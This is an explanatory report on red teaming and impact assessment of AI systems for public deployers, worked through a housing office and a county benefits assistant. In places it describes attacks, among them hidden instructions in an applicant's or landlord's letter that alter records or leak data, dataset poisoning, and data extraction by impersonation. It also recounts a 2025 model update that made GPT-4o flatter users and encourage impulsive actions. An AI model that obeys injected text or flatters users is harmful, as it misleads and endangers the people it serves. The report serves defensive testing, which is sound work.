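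Late repairs tend to cost more, partly because they come after people have been harmed. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), an impact-assessment method, ranks the responses to a harm: avoid it, mitigate it, restore the people affected to their earlier position, or compensate them. Early in a system's life, only the first two are relevant because no harm has happened yet. A deployer who finds a flaw during use may need all four.

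At conception, testers can only challenge the argument for the system. HUDERIA lists "zero questions" for this, covering whether AI suits the problem, whether existing processes would do the job better, whether the effects would be equitable across groups, whether the data and resources are adequate, and how people might misuse the system. Majumdar and colleagues also recommend that those in charge write down what the system must never do, because this often exposes unnoticed assumptions. Suppose the housing office wants its assistant because families wait six weeks for a decision. A challenger who reads the case files might find that landlords take five of those weeks to send documents, so faster ranking would save a few days at most.

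At the data stage, a deployer that buys a system built on a large language model can seldom examine the model's training data, but it can examine its own data, such as the past applications it uses for testing and the housing rules the assistant consults. If the past applications come only from families who completed the form, the office has no evidence about families who gave up halfway. Testers can also attack the data directly. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) lists dataset poisoning (planting corrupt examples) and back doors among the attacks possible before or during training.

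During development, the connections between a system's parts deserve as much attention as the parts. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) advises testers to obtain system and network diagrams and trace where the language model's output goes. Output that is harmless on a screen can do damage if another program runs it as a database query. If the housing assistant writes such queries, an instruction in one applicant's letter might alter another family's record.

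Release is the first chance to test the complete system, and often the first time outsiders are invited to test it. Japan AISI recommends holding the first red-teaming exercise before release and covering the whole system, not just selected parts or attacks. For earlier stages, it recommends a risk analysis from the attacker's point of view, starting in the planning phase, to reduce rework later. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency says that Australian agencies "must" test safety measures with harmful inputs and deliberate faults, but only "should" carry out red teaming. It also notes that a deployer may have to install a bought system in its own environment before formal testing can begin.

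*Shadow mode* is a useful step between red teaming and live use. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes it as running the system on real inputs without letting it change records or take any irreversible action. The housing assistant could rank this week's applications while caseworkers decide as usual, without seeing the rankings. Testers would then look for failures that their invented cases had missed. The trial would not give any applicant a wrong priority, but the system would still process real people's data.

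Once the system is in use, testers also examine the people who operate it. HUDERIA warns of an "illusory" sense of human oversight, in which a person nominally supervises work that the system largely does alone. A red team could add invented applications with obviously wrong priorities to the caseworkers' queue and count how many the caseworkers correct. The office would have to ensure that no real family lost its place and tell staff that such checks might happen. Surveys are a cheaper way to study how people work with a system, but the Digital Transformation Agency notes that interviews and live observation may provide better insights.

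Retirement is easy to forget because the system no longer does anything. Majumdar and colleagues point to personal data left in backups and other systems and procedures that depended on the old one. If another department copied the assistant's priority scores into its own records, a bad score could still harm families long after the housing office switched the assistant off.

### Is an early challenge red teaming?

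Majumdar and colleagues would use the name "red teaming" for all seven stages. This fits the history of the practice, since military red teams challenged plans before anyone carried them out. They argue that companies that test only what they have already built miss the point of red teaming. Using the name broadly also has a practical benefit, because an organisation that reserves the red team for the finished product may never let an independent person question the decision to build it, where the most serious mistake could lie.

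On the other hand, Majumdar and colleagues' own working definition of AI red teaming is structured testing to find flaws in AI systems, and at conception there is no system to test. A challenger can raise a strong objection, but can't provide an input and an output that somebody else can reproduce. The objection may also rest on values, such as whether a machine should rank homeless families at all, which no experiment will settle. Majumdar and colleagues also report that people in the field disagree about the scope of red teaming and how to judge it. A wider definition would make that disagreement worse, and it would let a deployer claim to have red-teamed a system after an afternoon's workshop on the business case.

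The case for separate names is stronger, at least in contracts and impact assessments, where people need to know what work somebody did. "Design challenge" would be an adequate name for the early work. Japan AISI makes a similar distinction when it recommends risk analysis during planning and red teaming before release. The name should depend on whether testers have something to run, whatever the stage. Planting false records in a data pipeline is red teaming even if nobody has trained the model yet, while a debate about a live system's purpose is a design challenge. The impact assessment should include both, since neither can replace the other, and both need independent people.

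### Iterative review in HUDERIA

HUDERIA is non-binding guidance for public and private organisations. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approved the general methodology in February 2025 and the first set of detailed resources, the COBRA model, in February 2026. COBRA stands for context-based risk analysis, the first of HUDERIA's four elements. The others are stakeholder engagement, a fuller assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan for mitigation and remedies.

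A COBRA analysis has four steps. The team first describes the system, its purpose and the people it may affect. It then looks for risk factors, or conditions that make harm more likely, in three areas: where the organisation will apply the system, how developers design and build it, and how the organisation deploys it. Next, the team maps the possible harms and estimates each one's probability and severity. Severity combines how serious the harm is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and how reversible it is. Finally, in triage, the team decides whether the system should go ahead and how much further assessment it needs.

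The 2026 resources turn the second step into specific questions. Several would make good starting points for a red team, including what motives people might have to corrupt or misuse the system and whether operators have enough training to step in when something goes wrong.

The review process then keeps the assessment up to date until the system is retired. The team plans in advance how it will monitor and reassess effects during each phase. HUDERIA describes two groups of changes that may call for reassessment. The first group comes from the project itself and includes changes to data, design, techniques or integration, as well as security vulnerabilities and harmful incidents. The second comes from outside the project, such as a new law, a different way of recording data, or a shift in people's behaviour that makes the training data out of date. For the housing office, a sudden rise in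 evictions could call for reassessment even if nobody had changed the software.

Repurposing also calls for a new or updated assessment. HUDERIA's example is a facial recognition system for confirming people's identity that is then used to pick out petty criminals at a concert. The software could be the same, but the people at risk and the consequences of an error are different.

HUDERIA leaves the exact triggers and thresholds to its users, and none of its four elements is a red-teaming exercise. This flexibility suits a method meant for many countries, but it does little to help an official decide whether a software update needs a new test. A deployer has to write its own list of triggers, preferably before release, when nobody has an update to defend yet.

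### What should trigger a new exercise

Teams can retest in two main ways. The cheaper way is to rerun attacks found in earlier tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning every attack that testers discover into an automated test and requiring each new version to pass the full set, called a regression suite, before release. The other way is to run a full exercise, in which people devise new attacks based on an updated impact assessment. This need not cover the whole system every time. Japan AISI suggests that, after release, teams could test one subsystem after another or concentrate on a particular threat.

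Rerunning the earlier tests is usually enough if the system still does the same job for the same people, with the same access to data and tools. A full red-teaming exercise is necessary if a change brings in new people who could be harmed, gives attackers a new way in, or lets the system do something new. Some of these changes would count as a significant modification under US federal policy, but smaller changes can be worth testing too.

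| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The vendor makes a routine update to the same model | Rerun; full exercise if old failures return or results shift for any group |
| The vendor replaces the model with a different one | Full exercise |
| Someone changes the system's standing instructions, filters or security measures | Rerun, with some new attacks on whatever changed |
| A new user group or language | Full exercise, limited to that group or language |
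| A new tool or data connection | Full exercise, limited to the connection and what it can reach |
| A new purpose | New impact assessment, then a full exercise |
| An incident or credible complaint | Reproduce it, add it to the suite and rerun; full exercise if the assessment had missed that kind of harm |
| A fixed date, at least once a year | Full exercise for high-impact AI; rerun for other systems |

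New languages need human testers because translating old attacks covers only the failures that English-speaking testers thought of. An applicant writing in Somali may describe a family's situation in ways that the first team never tried. New connections to other systems also need human testers, since they change what an attack can achieve. If the office lets its assistant send emails, the hidden text in a landlord's letter that could already move an applicant up the queue might also make the assistant email another family's details to a stranger.

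Annual testing catches changes that nobody reported and small changes that add up. It also lets testers try attack methods invented since the last exercise. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requirements, Australian agencies must already review high-risk uses at least every 12 months and recheck the impact assessment after any material change in scope, usage or operation.

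Reruns have two weaknesses. First, an AI system can give different answers to the same input, so a rerun can miss an attack that still works. If an attack works one time in ten, a single retry will miss it 90% of the time, and twenty independent retries will all miss it about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). The office should therefore repeat each old attack many times, on both the old and new versions if it can, and compare the success rates. Second, a developer may have blocked only the exact wording in the suite. Testers should add a few new variations to each rerun and replace attacks that have become too familiar.

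### When nobody tells the deployer about a change

All these triggers depend on somebody noticing the change. A deployer that uses a model through a vendor's online service may not notice, because the vendor can alter the model without the deployer installing anything.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how fast this can happen. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

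The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before launch and released the update anyway. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Afterwards it concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates.

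This happened in ChatGPT, a consumer product, but a public office would face the same problem if its vendor updated a model this way. The behaviour changed three times in less than a week. An annual or quarterly exercise would almost certainly have missed the faulty version, which people used for several days.

A contract is the obvious place to deal with this. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the procurement memorandum M-25-22, requires federal contracts to let agencies regularly monitor and evaluate a system, for example quarterly or twice a year. When agencies run independent evaluations, they must use data they have defined themselves, which the vendor should not be able to see. But agencies need only "consider" requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI enhancements, features or components. OMB also encourages, but does not require,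 terms under which each new version must meet performance standards before deployment, or the vendor must go back to the old version if the new one fails. An agency could therefore have the right to test a system but not know that it has changed and needs testing again.

A vendor could also argue that a retrained model is not a new feature, so the contract should name the changes that require notice, including changes to the model, its standing instructions, its filters and the data it retrieves. It should also give the deployer time to retest old findings before a change takes effect, except for urgent security fixes.

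Some services let customers stay on a named version, which can help if the vendor refuses. The office can record that version beside each recommendation. This only postpones the problem, because vendors eventually withdraw old versions. The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to understand the effects of automatic model updates and find out whether they can turn the updates off. It also warns that a system that learns while in use can change its behaviour without a formal update, so the office could not detect the change from the version number.

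The office can also look for changes itself. Each night it could send the assistant the same 50 invented applications, several times each, and compare the priorities with those of previous nights. If they shifted by more than the usual variation, the office would rerun the full test and call the vendor. The check would miss any change that did not affect those 50 cases, and the office would have to keep the cases from the vendor. If the office can get neither notice of changes nor a fixed version, its impact assessment should state that the system in use may differ from the one the red team tested, so that the official knows this before signing the risk acceptance.

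## Turning the impact assessment into a test plan

A test plan turns each general harm in the impact assessment into an objective, meaning a specific failure that testers try to produce, with an agreed way to recognise it. Without objectives, testers given only the warning that residents may receive wrong advice would not know whom to imitate or what to ask, and they could disagree about whether an answer was wrong enough to count.

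In a constructed example, a county plans an online assistant to answer residents' questions about public benefits. The assistant runs on a large language model and looks up the county's benefit rules, and residents who log in can ask about their own claims. The impact assessment names eight harms that a conversation with the assistant could cause. It also names five groups of users (pensioners, disabled people, carers, recent immigrants and people without a fixed address) and four languages (English, Spanish, Somali and Vietnamese).

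### From a harm to an objective

One of the eight harms is that the assistant tells eligible people they do not qualify. The county can turn this into an objective by answering five questions.

1. Who would suffer the harm? A carer who works part-time, writes in Somali and has no adviser to check the answer.
2. What would happen to that person? The carer does not apply and loses several months of payments.
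3. How could the system cause it? The assistant might say that any paid work rules out the benefit, quote last year's earnings limit, or mistranslate a rule.
4. What evidence would count as failure? The tester gives facts that make the carer eligible under the current rules, and the assistant says the carer does not qualify or advises against applying. The tester saves the conversation and gets the same result in a second, fresh one.
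5. Who decides whether the assistant failed? A benefits specialist who reads Somali and took no part in building the assistant.

The third question usually takes the most work. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) gives a procedure for answering it. The person planning the attack first writes a risk scenario, which describes an area of concern and the possible damage. An attack scenario then describes where the attacker gets in and which techniques the attacker combines. For a system built on a language model, testers check whether a harmful input can get past the filters in front of the model or into the documents the model uses, whether the model then produces a harmful output, and whether that output gets past any remaining checks.

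In the guide's privacy example, a model consults an internal database with confidential details about an organisation's members. Testers check whether the database holds more of these details than necessary, try to extract them by posing as a member, and see whether the model's answer reaches the tester. If the county tests its assistant this way, it also learns which safeguard needs repair.

However, the guide estimates damage largely from the organisation's point of view. For a model that can issue commands to other systems, it lists lost sales, a damaged reputation, a falling share price and shareholder lawsuits. The county should use the guide to work out how a harm could happen and its own assessment to describe the damage. Inventing user personas, as the guide advises, helps to connect the two, because a tester who plays the Somali-speaking carer will phrase questions differently from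 one who plays an attacker.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) also recommends working out likely risks before an exercise, based on early evaluations, known problem areas and expected uses. It suggests asking, for example, where the model might show bias. That question is reasonable for a general-purpose model, but a deployer can ask a more precise one because it knows who will use its system.

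### Harms that a red team can and cannot settle

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 review by Michael Feffer and four colleagues, separates "consentive" risks, which people agree are unacceptable in any context, from "dissentive" risks, whose definition or seriousness people dispute. Leaked private information is an example of the first and hate speech of the second. Of the 104 research papers in the review, 69 studied only dissentive risks and 19 only consentive ones, and Feffer's team criticised this balance. A public office can't drop contested harms, which make up much of an impact assessment, but it can sort its harms by the evidence that would settle each one.

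Tests for leaks of personal data can have a clear pass or fail result. Testers put invented claimants with unique names and case numbers into a test copy of the database, then try to make the assistant reveal them to the wrong person. The assistant fails if even one of those case numbers appears in an answer. Testers should also ask ordinary questions, because an assistant that refuses to answer anything would pass the leak test.

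The county can treat this objective as a "hard gate". The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from the Singaporean government agency IMDA, uses this term for severe or irreversible harms where even rare failures are unacceptable. Litmus, Singapore's testing service for government chatbots, has a default threshold of 95% safe responses, but a single answer that could seriously mislead citizens requires investigation. With a 95% threshold alone, the county's assistant could pass with 40 failures in 800 attempts, which would be far too many if the failures were leaks.

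Testing for unequal treatment requires measuring how results differ between groups. IMDA describes two methods, parity testing and perturbation testing. Parity testing compares results across groups statistically. Perturbation testing changes one attribute of a case, as the housing office's testers did when they rewrote an application in broken English. Red teamers can use perturbation testing to find which attributes affect the result, and a benchmark can then measure the size of the difference. The county could also compare the assistant with its telephone staff, although staff may treat groups unequally too.

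In either case, the county should set its thresholds before testing so that nobody can move them to fit the results. IMDA allows later changes if they are properly justified. For example, the county might tolerate more errors if it has since arranged for staff to check the answers.

Whether the county should automate benefits advice at all is a question for public consultation, not for a red team, as is the housing office's choice to rank families by machine. The test plan should still list the question and mark it as untested. NIST's *Measure*, part of the playbook for its AI risk framework, advises organisations to document the risks they will not measure and explain why.

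### An objective for a model that only gives scores

Most AI red-teaming methods were developed for chatbots and other generative systems, but many impact assessments concern models that only produce a score. ISO/IEC plans "technology-agnostic guidance" on red teaming, including objectives and attack vectors. In the meantime, the county can use the same five questions to write an objective for a scoring model.

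Suppose the county also has a model that gives every claim a fraud score from 0 to 100, and staff suspend payment on any claim above 70 while they investigate. An honest claimant who has stayed at four addresses in a year could go weeks without money if the model treats frequent moves as a sign of fraud.

Testers write 200 realistic, honest claims with one address each. They then copy each claim and change only the address history, from one address to four. The county might decide beforehand that the model fails if this change raises more than two of the 200 scores above 70. A benefits lawyer and a worker from a homelessness charity judge whether the claims are realistic and whether frequent moves could ever justify a higher score.

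A conventional scoring model normally gives the same record the same score, so testers can test new claims instead of repeating old ones. They can also start with an honest claim that scores 40 and look for the smallest realistic change that raises the score above 70, which may expose a pattern nobody suspected. But to compare error rates between groups, the county needs past claims whose outcomes it has reliably established.

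### What earlier exercises left undecided

The organisers of some well-known exercises did not define their objectives this closely. Besides research papers, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined six exercises, which tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and various models at DEF CON in 2023. Feffer's team found these exercises by searching for reports and news stories, so the sample reflects what organisations chose to disclose, as they acknowledge.

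Even these six differed widely. Some organisations held one round of testing, while Microsoft and OpenAI used early rounds to decide what to test next. Goals ranged from investigating national security risks to finding any "harmful" behaviour. Crowd workers and conference visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, whereas two exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Only half of the organisations published examples of the harmful behaviour they found, and none published the full costs of its testing. Every exercise found problems that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none led to a decision not to release the model.

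Organisers often kept the goal broad, hoping testers would explore widely, but some testers with limited time kept attacking the same risk because it was easy to get a harmful answer there.

The review ends with questions for organisers. Before an exercise, they should establish which version they are testing and which safeguards it already has, which vulnerability they are looking for and why it takes priority, how much risk is acceptable, how they will judge success, and who belongs on the team. During the exercise, the questions cover testers' instructions, access, methods and tools, and whether their resources resemble a real adversary's. Afterwards, organisers should record who will see the report, what resources the exercise used, whether it met its criteria, who will make the fixes, and how anyone will check that they work.

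A good impact assessment already explains why a harm takes priority and whom it affects, so the county would have those explanations to work from. The question bank has no model answers, though, and Feffer's team offered it as a starting point for discussion.

Later work has developed parts of it. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a study based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, includes a list of twelve design choices that refers to the questions. One choice is whether to examine only the system or also the organisation around it. Another is whether testers look for failures named in advance or use their own judgement. The instructions for Adversarial Nibbler, an exercise on AI-generated images, combined the two approaches by prioritising open exploration while naming four very broad categories of failure.

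### Who sets the targets

Someone has to decide which harms become test objectives, and that decision can change how the system appears to behave. Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024), in *Red Teaming AI*, pointed out that a system may look non-discriminatory only because nobody asked the red team to look for discrimination. They also warned that overly prescriptive instructions limit testers to risks the organisers already expected.

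The people who define failure have similar power, because they decide how toxic an answer must be to count as a failure and how long testers should try before calling an attack unsuccessful. Fazelpour and colleagues want organisations to be open about how and why they chose the targets, the team and the standards of success. They also call for independent oversight and, at least in some cases, democratic input. Without clear standards, they argue, companies can certify their own products and control how they are held to account.

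A deployer might object that it is legally responsible for the service, knows it best, and cannot hold a public debate about every test plan. That is fair, but the deployer also stands to benefit from a favorable result. One answer is to let many people add test objectives but very few remove them. Residents' groups, caseworkers and the red team could each add a harm to the county's list. Only the official who will sign the risk acceptance could remove one, and would have to give a written reason. The developer could comment on the list but not change it.

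This arrangement has to be planned. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red-teaming practice, found that red teams often develop test strategies alone or with a few selected experts. It also found that defence teams who know a standard list of risks in advance often strengthen the system against those risks, so testers gain less from using the same categories. The county should therefore tell the developer which harms matter but keep the test cases private, as with the housing office's nightly checks.

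### Fixed and open objectives

A fixed objective specifies in advance a harm and what counts as failure. With an open objective, testers get a realistic situation and look for anything that could hurt someone. IMDA recommends open-ended testing for blind spots and for problems that emerge over several messages.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, studied how much the wording of an objective matters. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that instructions varied in thirteen ways, including length, examples and definitions of harm. They then had an AI model rewrite the instructions from five real exercises to name one of three types of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest wording named only that category, the middle wording specified loss of life, and the narrowest also specified instructions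 for making the poison ricin. An AI attacker used the resulting 45 sets of instructions in 22,500 attempts against five models.

The attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced a failure, was 18.3% with the broadest wording, 16.1% with the middle one and 17.3% with the narrowest. The gap was larger for some harms and models. For attacks meant to harm people's autonomy, the rate against one older model fell from 23.8% with broad wording to 9.7% with narrow wording. For psychological harm, narrow wording had the highest success rate overall. Instructions with examples had a higher success rate than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), but they also differed in other ways, so the examples may not be the cause.

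Human testers may react differently from the AI attacker, but the results still support Fazelpour and colleagues' view that setting targets is important. Coverage is the share of the relevant harms, users, languages, uses and system parts that an exercise tests. Feffer and colleagues call it "largely a design decision, not a discovery", and conclude that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that testers were never told to look for. A deployer should keep the exact instructions with the results. For the most severe harms, it could also give some testers a broad version of the objective and others a narrow one.

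A reasonable starting point is to spend two-thirds of testers' time on fixed objectives and one-third on open ones. Fixed objectives get the larger share because the official who signs the assessment needs evidence on each testable harm, and because testers can repeat them after an update. Open objectives need more than a spare hour at the end, so that testers have time to follow a lead. The ratio is a judgement, not a research finding. A first exercise on an unfamiliar system might justify an equal split, while a retest after a small update might need little open work.

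The county has budgeted 800 attempts for its fixed objectives, and each attempt is a fresh conversation aimed at one harm. At 15 minutes each, including the written record, they take 200 hours, so the county would add 100 hours of open testing. Hours are a better measure than attempts for open testing because a tester may spend an afternoon on one conversation. Some open testers should start before they see the list of eight harms, and organisers should ask them to move on once they have documented a weakness. If a tester finds that the assistant gives confident, wrong advice about immigration status, the county can add that harm to its assessment and write a fixed objective for it for the next exercise.

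### Dividing 800 attempts

Eight harms, five user groups and four languages make 160 combinations. Language needs to be a separate dimension of the plan because a failure may take a different form in each language. For a 2024 exercise on cultural bias, IMDA brought in experts from nine Asian countries to describe how stereotypes differed between those countries. The testers found bias in everyday use as well as under attack. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) focused on data leakage, with more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries.

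If the county divides its budget evenly, each combination gets five attempts. It could instead give ten attempts per combination to the three harms it considers most severe and two per combination to the others. The table shows the totals for each harm.

| Harm | What counts as failure | Even split | Split by severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible people hear that they do not qualify | The current rules contradict the answer | 100 | 200 |
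| Personal data leaks | An invented claimant's details reach somebody else | 100 | 200 |
| The assistant misses an emergency | It offers no human help to someone without food or at risk of suicide | 100 | 200 |
| A resident misses a deadline | The answer gives a wrong date or omits the date | 100 | 40 |
| A resident makes a false declaration | The assistant advises leaving out income that the rules require | 100 | 40 |
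| One group gets poorer advice | Its answers contain fewer correct points than answers to matched questions from another group | 100 | 40 |
| A resident receives a demeaning reply | Two of three reviewers judge it demeaning | 100 | 40 |
| A resident cannot reach staff | The assistant withholds or misstates the contact details | 100 | 40 |
| Total | | 800 | 800 |

Splitting the attempts evenly lets the county compare groups and languages on equal numbers, and nobody has to defend a ranking of harms. But it also means less testing where mistakes matter most. The test for a suicidal message from a disabled Somali speaker gets five attempts, the same as the test for a demeaning reply, and five attempts can easily miss an occasional failure.

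Ranking harms lets the county double its attempts on the three most severe, but it then learns very little about the other five. Two attempts per combination are far too few to compare the quality of advice between groups. The ranking could also be wrong. A missed deadline can harm a family as much as a mistaken refusal, and the county might never discover that the assistant often gets deadlines wrong.

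The severity-based split is the better choice if the county can measure the quality of advice separately, with a larger set of matched questions. The county could also reserve part of the budget for combinations that produce borderline answers, since IMDA suggests repeating a smaller set of such cases when repeating every test would take too many resources. With either split, the county should record the number of attempts for each combination in the assessment. Officials could then see, for example, that testers asked about deadlines only twice as a disabled Vietnamese speaker, so finding no problems there is weak evidence.

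## Choosing the testers and keeping them independent

The county now has a test plan for its benefits assistant and must decide who will carry it out. The company that built the assistant could start next week and already knows many of its weak points, but it wants the assistant to pass. An outsider has less reason to hide a failure but may need weeks to learn the system. Hiring an outsider is not enough to make the test independent, because an outside firm that the developer chose, paid and briefed may have less freedom than the county's own audit office.

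### Selection, pay, scope, access and publication

Testers are independent to the extent that the developer and deployer do not influence who selects them, who pays them, who sets the scope, who controls access, and who may publish. An arrangement can be more independent in some of these respects than in others.

Selbst's worry that assessors will try to please the industry applies to both how testers are chosen and how they are paid. A developer that has worked with two firms may rehire the one it found "easier". Pay has the most influence when the tester's last instalment depends on the client accepting the report. Other business with the client can influence the tester more than the testing fee does. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while also working for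 it as a consultant. For the same reason, the county should not hire a firm to test safeguards that the firm helped to design.

An honest report can mislead if the tests are too narrow. For example, the developer might ask for tests in English only, and the county might take a clean result as evidence that the system works well for its Somali speakers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that customers can mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. The warning is sound, although Desai's company sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter standards.

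A developer can also weaken a test by restricting access, for example by issuing accounts late or limiting the number of questions per day. Testers who will need the developer's permission again next year may soften this year's report. A tester who is not allowed to publish has little recourse if the client ignores a finding. The right to publish is useful even if nobody exercises it, because a developer gains less from pressing a tester in private if the tester can publish the results anyway.

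### Five ways to arrange the testing

The table shows the usual position under five arrangements. Contracts and laws can change almost any entry.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who controls access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Another unit of the same organisation | Senior management | The organisation | The unit, if management lets it | The team that runs the system, unless management overrules it | The organisation |
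| A contractor paid by the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, through the contract | Developer | Usually the developer, unless the contract gives the tester this right |
| A tester appointed by a public body | Public body | Public body, or developers through a common fund | Public body | Developer, under a legal or contractual duty | Public body, and the tester if the terms allow |
| An open public exercise | Organisers, though participants choose to come | Organisers and sponsors | Organisers, often with the developer | Developer, through test accounts | Organisers, and participants within the event's rules |

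The developer's own team knows the system best and works the fastest. It can read the code, fix a flaw and retest the same afternoon, without sharing confidential information with outsiders. However, its members answer to managers who have promised a release date, and the public cannot know what the team left out of its findings.

If another unit of the same organisation does the testing, such as a security department or an audit office, details of the system stay in-house and the testers have some inside knowledge. How frank they are depends on whom they report to. An audit office that answers to the county's elected board can be blunt about a project that the benefits director favours, but it may hesitate to embarrass the county as a whole. The internal reviewer under US federal policy is in a similar position, while Canada's peer reviewers may come from outside government.

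A contractor brings skills and experience from other systems. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large AI developers, sees outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, provide an independent method and supplement a developer's expertise. Confidentiality agreements let the developer share sensitive material, and a contractor can usually start within weeks. The weakness is that a contractor has a reason to be less candid, because the developer pays it and decides whether to hire it again.

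A tester appointed by a public body is freer to be candid with the developer. But public procurement is slow, and the developer may tell the tester no more than it has to. There may also be few testers to appoint. *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), found that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind the pace of AI development. A public body also has its own interests. If the county appoints the tester of its own assistant, it is also the deployer, and it may not want bad news a month before launch.

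Open exercises bring in people whom no contractor would think to hire, and hundreds of participants are hard to silence. But these exercises take months to organise, most participants know little about the system, and organisers cannot safely share real case files or unreleased security details with so many people.

The county could reasonably use two of these arrangements in turn. The developer's team would test first and fix the obvious flaws, so that the county doesn't pay outsiders to find them. The county would then hire an outside tester to carry out its own test plan, and the audit office would manage the contract instead of the benefits department. If the county can afford only one round, it should pay for the outside test, because the developer has its own reasons to test first.

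### What changed when polluters stopped hiring their auditors

The strongest evidence that such arrangements affect what people report comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm, which visited three times a year to measure air and water pollutants. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

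The system already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while taking all the required samples at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some auditors had probably not taken the measurements they reported.

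The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

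Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of these readings were just below it. The new rules cut these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants differ). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

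Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' reports under the two sets of rules and found that the firms reported more truthfully under the new ones. A firm's honesty may therefore depend on the terms of each job, which a county would miss if it checked only the testing firm's reputation.

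Duflo and colleagues also cite two studies of credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its business-side team. This suggests that a separate unit within the same organisation can be useful. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

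### How far the Gujarat result applies to red teaming

The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argued that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor. Repeat readings alone would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. Random assignment would not help if the fee was too low to pay for the work. A public body that copies only the random assignment should not expect an 80% improvement.

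Duflo and colleagues cautioned that the results may not apply to other sectors, and AI testing differs from pollution auditing. A second team can measure a chimney's pollution with the same equipment. A red team's report is harder to check, because a second team would often find different failures even if both were honest. Gujarat also had dozens of certified firms and a regulator that could close a plant, whereas a county may know of three suitable testers and have no power over the developer beyond its contract.

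Some of the design still applies. If several counties buy similar assistants, they could pay into a common fund, agree on a flat fee that covers the work, and draw a tester at random from a list of qualified firms. For its fixed objectives, this county could have a second firm repeat 20% of the 800 attempts, or 160 conversations, which would take 40 hours. As with reruns after an update, the county should compare failure rates, not single answers. The second firm should also re-judge some of the saved conversations without seeing the first firm's verdicts, which takes little work and can expose a tester who records failures as passes.

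Repeating attempts will not reveal a tester who put little effort into the open objectives, but the county could detect one by planting known flaws. It controls the benefit rules that the assistant looks up, so it could put last year's earnings limit and a few other errors into the test copy and see which ones the testers report. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector notices.

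A flat fee for testers is safer unless the county can reliably measure their accuracy. Paying for each failure would give them a reason to submit many trivial ones, and a bonus for finishing on time would give them a reason not to pursue a lead. The Gujarat bonus rewarded auditors for accuracy, whatever pollution level they reported. The county should also test through ordinary user accounts where it can, because a developer that knows which accounts belong to testers could apply stricter filters to them. In Gujarat, plants knew the dates of the auditors' visits and could have run their pollution controls harder on those days.

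### OpenAI's dismissals and contact with outside evaluators

Outside testers often depend on the developer's employees to explain the system and supply records, so these employees must also be free to speak. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how difficult it can be to ensure this.

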